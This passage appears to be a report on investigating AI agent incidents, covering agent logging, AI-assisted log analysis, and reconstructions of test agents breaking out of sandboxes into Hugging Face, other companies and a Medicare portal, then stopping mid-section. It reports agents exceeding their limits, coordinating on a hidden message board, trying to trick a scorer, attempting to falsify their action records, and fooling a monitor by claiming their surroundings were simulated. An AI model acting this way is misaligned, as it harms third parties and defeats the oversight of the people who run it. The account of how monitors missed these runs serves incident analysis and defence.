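Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 simulated tasks, half of them with a fault such as a planted instruction or a reused approval. Their software found the step that caused the fault in 10.8 per cent of the faulty runs using OpenTelemetry records, 16.7 per cent using a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3 per cent using their full records. Without the fields that trace each piece of text to its source, the last figure fell to 48.3 per cent. They designed both the faults and the records, so 98.3 per cent is probably optimistic. The drop to 48.3 per cent is more informative, because it suggests that a long log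 is of limited use unless it records where its contents came from.

### Language models as log investigators

The victim of an attacker's agent usually has to work from its own computers' logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can investigate such logs. They built 51 scenarios of attacks and harmless activity and gave five models four tasks, including identifying stolen data.

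The models did best on data theft. Using condensed logs, GPT-5 found all seven thefts and raised three false alarms in about 76,000 log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found all seven but raised 37 false alarms, so only about one in six of its alerts was real. It did worse when asked only whether an excerpt showed an attack, flagging 116 of 145 harmless excerpts in one of the two datasets.

Seven thefts are too few for a reliable detection rate, and both models are well behind the best of late 2026. The scenarios covered only seconds or minutes of activity, most of them around a known event. An investigator searching months of logs would face far more harmless lines for each real theft. A million lines would produce about 39 false alarms at GPT-5's rate, few enough for a person to check in a day or two, and nearly 500 at Gemini's.

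### Correct answers without evidence

A model can also name the right record without any evidence for its answer. Yun, Kim and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank (*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, 2026). In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. The agent identified its source only by the label "in-3", and a separate table linked each label to a stored record.

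Yun and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to name the records that the agent had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, the question was impossible to answer without the table, so when they withheld it, the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet gave that response in 2 of the 28 cases and named a source in the other 26, and 22 of those answers matched the full record. Luna gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 12 matched.

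Most scoring methods would have counted Sonnet's 22 correct guesses as successes. In an investigation, such guesses are dangerous because a reader cannot tell them from the four wrong answers, which were also guesses. Agreement between two models adds little protection, because both sometimes made the same unsupported guess.

With the table, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched labels to records handled all 64 cases correctly with or without the table. Investigators should keep such tables with the log and use ordinary code for any question it can answer. The study covered only 13 tasks in one simulated bank and did not test human investigators, who might be more careful or make the same guesses.

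The label "in-3" was part of the agent's own account of what it had done. Yun and colleagues treat such an account as evidence of what the agent wrote, not of why it acted. Harrow's tool log could prove that the agent submitted a particular address and that the email service accepted the message. The agent's statement that it had sent the list to Jon Marsh proves only that the agent said so, and although literally true, it misled the manager.

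Researchers disagree about whether to keep the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, can contain private material, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues value it as evidence despite its unreliability. It seems worth keeping where the contract allows, because it might quote a planted instruction that has since disappeared from its source, or mention a file that nobody had thought to check. Such details are only leads until the investigator confirms them in the tool log.

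### How long to keep the records

The main argument for keeping full records for a long time is that incidents can stay hidden for months, as Anthropic's January 2026 incident did. A company that deleted all its records after 30 days would have had none from the time of the incident to search.

The basic record is cheap to store. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand logged events needs about half a megabyte, and that a million such runs a day would need half a terabyte. That is about 180 terabytes a year, which a company operating on that scale can manage. Full text takes more space, and screenshots from agents that work by looking at a screen can take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes for the same thousand events.

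Privacy is a stronger objection. A full transcript copies whatever the agent read, which may include medical details or passwords. The people this information is about have usually not been told that a second copy exists. The copies also accumulate in one place, so anyone who broke into the log store could take more than any single agent had leaked.

An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by storing the contents separately from the record of events. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems that handle sensitive data or produce large volumes of it. The trace keeps a reference to the contents, which sit in another store with its own access controls. The organisation can then delete the contents after a month or two and keep the times, tools, destinations and hashes for much longer.

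Seven months after the leak, Harrow would still have the log entry showing that its agent emailed a file to Marsh's address, along with the file's hash. If that hash matched the hash of the customer list in Harrow's file store, it would prove which file had left, and Harrow could count the 3,100 customers in its own copy. But Harrow could no longer read the manager's request or the address book results, so it might never learn why the leak happened.

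Hashes need some protection too, because anyone who obtained the plain hash of a phone number could hash every possible number until one matched. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

Encryption can limit what an auditor sees. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each event has its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The company can also erase an event's contents by destroying the event's key, but it must also destroy or replace the batch's shared key, because the software derives every event key from it. The hash chain stays intact because it covers only a hash of the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR's rules on erasure. Compliance may depend on what the remaining record reveals about a person.

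Splitting the records works only if the organisation stops the deletion when it suspects a leak. It needs a way to freeze the relevant transcripts at the first credible report, including any copies its model provider holds. If transcripts expire after 30 days and the lawyers take five weeks to decide whether to freeze them, the planted instruction that caused the leak may already have been deleted.

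### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some of this, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

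None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
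| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

This amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR's breach rules.

The Act requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could probably comply with a log that its own staff can edit.

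Many agents that handle sensitive data will fall outside these duties. Harrow's agent, which searches files and sends email, is not a high-risk use, and neither are most coding assistants. Even where the duties apply, six months may be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so a company that kept its logs for only the legal minimum could have deleted the evidence a few weeks before anyone looked.

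## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took source code, credentials and private benchmark files. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published technical accounts, which is rare for the developer and the victim in such a case. Until 20 July, each company held part of the record and did not know that the other had the rest.

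The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it had left off the safeguards its products use to block hacking. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents that got stuck left messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used Artifactory to reach the internet.

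About 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

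### Three warnings inside OpenAI

On 26 May agents used Artifactory to reach the internet for the first time. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed publicly, and used them to write to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this use of the tokens led to the July intrusion, but agents were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke in.

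On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something in OpenAI's research network was scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents then sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it failed late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known flaw blocked. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again.

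Any of these signals could have led OpenAI to halt the tests before the theft from Hugging Face. The main failure was that knowledge of the message board did not reach the people who needed it. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July compromise were unaware of it or its significance. They fixed the flaw and let the same kind of agent return to the same unsolved tasks.

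The setting probably also made the signs look less serious, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like one doing its assigned task. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, but it would account for the advice to let the June run continue.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so it may not work as well on an unfamiliar one. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and in June staff investigated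 an alert but let the test continue.

### What Hugging Face detected

A Hugging Face production server first returned secret configuration data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on Monday 13 July, and the last action it recovered dates from 14:14 UTC that day. The agents had therefore been extracting data for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the correlation of several signals with exposing the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later acknowledged that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody put them together in time. Both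 accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It thought the system was built on a tool for security research, but it did not know whose system it was or which language model it used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Neither guess was right, because most of the agents ran on a model that only a few OpenAI staff could use.

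### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, wanting to know whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's Black Hat talk, but OpenAI's later written report is probably more reliable.

In hindsight, the announcement gave OpenAI good reason to check its own agents. It described a security-research tool running in many sandboxes, on a weekend when OpenAI had been running hacking tests in sandboxes. Agents had also used Artifactory to fetch material from Hugging Face, so a search of Artifactory's records might have revealed the connection. OpenAI does not report searching them on 17 July.

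At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and later that day they gained administrator access to a cluster of its servers. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They still had no indication that the activity was related to the Hugging Face intrusion.

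The link came from an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store tools, credentials and data. OpenAI preserved the files. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them and asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

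The matching credentials suggested a link but were weak evidence on their own. Agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and OpenAI does not say whether the two that matched were among them. If they were, an unrelated intruder could have found the same list. The shared storage account was better evidence, though its login details had also leaked publicly. The network name was probably the strongest evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

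In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team discovered the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the August report shows that this attack played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the 19 July alert that started the investigation would not have occurred. Hugging Face might still have traced the intrusion through the network name, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that name or whether it had recognised the name.

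### Recovering 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, added much more detail to the companies' shared understanding of the case. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

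Many of the actions took place on computers that Hugging Face did not own. The agents had first taken over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, was running on Modal's servers, and they used it as a base for the whole campaign. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base. Investigators used those logs to work out which commands the agents had run, then compared the commands with Hugging Face's own records, mainly from the servers that process datasets and the interface through which other programs use the platform.

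The daily totals show how much the retrieved logs added:

| Date | Actions recovered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. The 4,914 actions from the first two days, 28 per cent of the total, would therefore have left few traces in Hugging Face's own logs. Without records from the agents' base, a company's timeline would have omitted the preparation for the break-in.

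The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage, because most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, on the agent's caution. He said it made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

### What language models did in the analysis

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the attack log. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, extracted traces that could identify the same intruder elsewhere, and separated real effects from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days.

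Decoding was probably more important than speed. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so investigators could not read the evidence in the logs directly. noze reports that a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic. A company that relied on the plain scan could have left the other three quarters of those credentials in use.

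A wrong decoding usually produces gibberish, so a readable result is probably correct. Deciding whether an action had a real effect or was a decoy takes judgement, so those conclusions are harder to trust. Models can answer such questions confidently without evidence, as Yun and colleagues found in their simulated bank, so a person needs to check the underlying records.

Even a good reconstruction from the victim's side had limits. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Greenblatt counted about 700 agents. Hugging Face also inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. This was partly right, but Greenblatt found that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the answer to their task but wrongly believed the scorer would reject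 an answer obtained by cheating.

This could only have come from the transcripts. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, but it is fairly good here because many agents gave similar reasons and then acted on them.

### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. This required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers.

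The refusals put the defender at a disadvantage, since the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards. But the providers could not easily tell defenders from attackers, because a request to decode an attack looks much the same whoever sends it, and an attacker can easily claim to be investigating one. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards.

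Providers can also vet security teams in advance and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for this, but a company that applies in the middle of an attack may have to wait. Unlike vetting, running a model locally also keeps sensitive data on the company's own systems. The attack logs contained live credentials, and with GLM-5.2 none of them left Hugging Face's systems.

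### What the record may still lack

The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It retrieved only some of the logs from the agents' base and decoded most of the disguised material. Agents also reached Hugging Face through other services, including OpenAI's Artifactory, without going through that base. Hugging Face would have seen these requests arrive but might have struggled to connect them to the same intruder.

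OpenAI could fill some of these gaps with its transcripts. Responders had also preserved the old storage before the July rebuild cleared the message board, so OpenAI could trace events from before the rebuild. If they had just deleted the damaged service, OpenAI might have lost the best record of how its agents had learned to cooperate.

Greenblatt reports that some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors.

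The published accounts were still incomplete in September. That month, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, written by outside researchers, used public traces alone to describe many previously unknown actions by the agents.

### What left Hugging Face

Each company worked out the losses from its own end. Hugging Face used its access records, the decoded traffic and its network flow logs, which record how much data moved between which machines but not what the data was. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and messages, Artifactory's records and the files from the storage account. OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and taken the following:

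| Data | Evidence that it left | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Four private code repositories | Agents downloaded them on 13 July from outside, through Hugging Face's private network | Where every copy went |
| A 731 MB private file from CyberGym, a related hacking test | It reached the base on Modal and then OpenAI's own test environment on 12 July | Very little, since OpenAI was the recipient |
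| A 16 MB private CyberGym archive | Agents encrypted it and posted it in five parts to a public dataset | Whether an outsider downloaded the parts and could decrypt them |
| Rows from private datasets | An agent copied some into a public dataset | Who read them there |
| Credentials for databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and code storage, with dozens of keys to other companies' services | Agents shared many of them and used some | Whether anyone else obtained copies |
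| Limited results from an internal database | Agents' software uploaded them to a public dataset | How many records they included |

The large CyberGym file is the clearest proven leak in the case, because OpenAI can show both that it left and that it arrived. Receipt is much harder to prove for what the agents posted to public Hugging Face datasets, which they used to pass data to one another, and OpenAI gives no figures for outside downloads. Encryption protected the archive to some extent, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it also protected the copied rows.

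Hugging Face describes the losses differently from OpenAI, which counts files and rows, so readers cannot match the two lists item by item. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned internal datasets and credentials but no source code, while OpenAI's August report puts the number of repositories at four.

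According to noze, Hugging Face also concluded from its flow logs that nobody had extracted its internal database in bulk. Flow logs are good evidence for this because copying a whole database produces a large transfer. They are much weaker evidence against small extractions, which can pass as ordinary traffic. OpenAI found that some database results did leave.

The finding that the agents did not tamper with Hugging Face's published software is firmer. Hugging Face compared the digital fingerprints of its packages with the expected ones, and they matched. According to noze, Hugging Face also reviewed its private code and found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). But OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository on a branch that no longer exists, and that the change never reached a release. Both accounts can be correct if the review covered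 only what was still in the repository. An investigator who wants to know what happened, and not just whether the code is safe now, has to examine deleted branches too.

### Which other organisations the agents reached

On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage material, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI said did not contribute to the attack. Agents had entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services but said it was notifying them directly.

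The August report gives details of two organisations. At Organization 1, agents used one customer's account from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI found no evidence of harm beyond that account. At Modal, the agents took full control of a customer's program, but Modal confirmed that its platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached.

The finding about Modal is stronger than the one about Organization 1, because Modal could check its own systems. OpenAI's transcripts cover only its agents' side of what happened at Organization 1, and OpenAI does not report whether Organization 1 searched its own records. OpenAI also does not say what the customer on Modal found, although the agents used that customer's program as their base for the entire campaign.

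The agents also used public websites for storing text, taking screenshots and capturing web requests. OpenAI does not count these sites as compromised, since the agents used them as any visitor could. They still matter to an investigator because each may have kept a copy of stolen data or a record of where it went next.

### How far outsiders have checked the findings

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings but does not say which findings CrowdStrike checked. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. The law firm Debevoise advises its clients that such an arrangement makes it easier to keep an investigator's report confidential.

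The investigation by METR and Redwood was more independent, because neither group took payment from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved and why, but excluded the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their work therefore strongly supports the account of the agents' conduct, but does not confirm the list of stolen data or the number of organisations affected.

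The best check on those is that the two companies' accounts mostly agree. This is good evidence because they started from different logs, and Hugging Face had finished much of its reconstruction before it knew OpenAI was involved. But it is weaker than it could be, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's July timeline and both companies had customers to reassure.

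## Searching old transcripts for undiscovered leaks

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for similar cases. OpenAI also went back through its own past runs that summer. Unlike the Hugging Face investigation, these reviews did not start from a reported intrusion, so the developers had to search millions of runs for a few bad ones without knowing whether there were any.

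Anthropic had not been looking for such runs systematically. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling reveals common problems more reliably than rare ones. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six runs. Checking one random transcript in a hundred would have given a 6 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six, and checking one in ten would have given a 47 per cent chance.

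### From 141,006 test runs to 481 million transcripts

The first search covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents occurred in tests from an outside company, Irregular, that required Claude to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

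Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had AI agents search the old transcripts. By the day after the search began, the company had identified three incidents. They had gone unnoticed for up to three months, mainly because nobody had looked for them.

Anthropic had asked METR to investigate, and while collecting material for METR, staff discovered the set of transcripts that this search had missed, and with it the January incident. Preparing for the investigation was therefore useful in itself, because Anthropic had to work out which records it held.

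Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It lists the sources as its red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses), many tests unrelated to hacking, training exercises, logs of agents that other agents had started, "and more". It does not mention customers' conversations.

The wider search began with an automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent of those searched, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

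Anthropic had already found all four incidents, three of them among the first 141,006 runs, before it ran a wider search of transcripts to check for anything the earlier searches might have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the mistaken impression that Anthropic needed the wider search to find the four incidents.

Studying the runs that mattered took people much longer than finding them. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In one, the model discovered the outside company only at its 1,816th action, so someone who skimmed the beginning would have seen an ordinary exercise. Investigators mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts, unlike an ordinary access log, also let them restart models from chosen points, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether the models would act differently.

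### What Claude took

According to SecurityWeek, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its target in the January incident by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This made the task impossible, and the model tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test prevented this. The model then broke into a third party's system, where it retrieved credentials, gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

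Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because its fictional target had the same name. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

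On 27 July, four days after the search began, Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations it had identified. By 30 July it had reached two of them. Neither had detected the activity, so they might never have learned of it without the review.

Notifying victims early made the reports less accurate. The July report described access to the database in the Opus 4.7 case. The September assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. The victims were still better off with an incomplete notice in July than a complete one in September,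 because they had credentials to replace.

In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, some members of Congress criticised Anthropic for withholding information they had requested and for leaving an April incident undetected for roughly three months. They also asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings.

### How a model's reasoning can mislead a search

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors for internal work would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor is a language model with a second filter behind it, and it reads transcripts after the event, as a look-back review does. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, so Anthropic did not expect that it would have raised the incident. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and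 left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

The monitor would have flagged the incident in the research model's transcript, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The tool calls and results alone did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed.

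A developer that searched transcripts only with the reasoning included, or only with it left out, would therefore probably have missed one of these two incidents. Searching both ways costs roughly twice as much and produces more false alarms, but it seems worthwhile for runs that had internet access.

The model's reasoning in the January transcript would have been little help. Anthropic found that only 1 per cent of the model's written thoughts raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party, and these were all close together, so a search for signs of doubt could easily have missed them. The tool calls were better evidence because they recorded the addresses the model had contacted.

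Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests having reviewers judge each tool result in isolation, so that they don't first read hours of argument for a particular conclusion. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real.

### The arithmetic of rare events

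Suppose one in 10 million of the 481 million transcripts contained a leak, about 48 in all. If the first stage caught 80 per cent of them, about 38 would be among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and 10 would remain among the 472 million that nobody examined further. Only about one in 240,000 flagged transcripts would contain a leak.

The second stage has to reduce 9.2 million transcripts to a number that people can read. The next table assumes this stage catches 90 per cent of the leaks it receives, or about 35, and varies the share of harmless transcripts it passes on by mistake.

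| Harmless transcripts passed on | Number for people to read | Harmless transcripts per leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 270 |
| 0.01% | 920 | 27 |

At ten minutes each, 9,200 transcripts would take one person about nine months to read. If the second stage wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, there would be ten times as much to read. Even if the readers made no mistakes, this search would find 35 of the 48 leaks.

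When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training exercises, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer who has read 270 harmless transcripts since the last real leak may well make the same mistake.

The rate of one in 10 million is invented. The four known incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Those were the severe cases, and smaller leaks are probably more common.

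The wider search found all four known severe incidents again, which gives some idea of how many others it might have missed. A search with an 80 per cent chance of catching each incident would catch all four 41 per cent of the time, while one with a 50 per cent chance would do so only 6 per cent of the time. The search is therefore unlikely to be very poor, but four incidents are too few to show whether it is good or excellent. The result also makes the search look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic knew about those incidents when it designed the search.

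A developer could estimate what share of leaks its search finds by planting artificial leaks among the transcripts and counting how many the search detects. If it planted 100 and found 80, the true share would probably be between 71 and 87 per cent, provided that the artificial leaks resembled real ones. The developer would probably learn less from checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If 10 of 472 million contained leaks, a sample of 10,000 would have about a one in 5,000 chance of including any of them.

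### Smaller incidents and other developers

Anthropic had found no other incidents "of similar or worse severity", but on 9 October it reported several less severe ones from its tests and its own use of Claude. These included cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the incidents involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House on those.

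In one case, Claude submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it published its report. The police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they had no way of knowing that an AI agent had written it.

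Organisations that test models for developers discovered other incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a hacking test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Three days later, the institute detected unusual data transfers through its security monitoring and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had exceeded the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its developer, OpenAI (2026). OpenAI heard about them on 3 August and published an account the next day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

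In one of these events, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another company's agent had left in public. GitHub's records of that token would therefore combine the actions of both companies' agents, and an investigator would need transcripts from the tests to tell them apart.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during a test. The website's domain matched the name of a fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 case, and the misconfiguration was similar. Anthropic had contacted Irregular two days earlier, so Anthropic's review may have led to this discovery too. When one developer finds a fault, others that use the same testing company have good reason to search their own records.

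Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). By then, four major developers had acknowledged that models under test had entered outside organisations' systems.

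### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's look-back review uncovered the Australian case. The case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from these tabled documents.

An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where anyone can download statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia runs both the scheme and the portal.

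The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting interface without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because 5 am on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in the United States.

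OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The agency's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, about 35 hours after it had arrived. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced it on 24 September.

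#### What the agent reached

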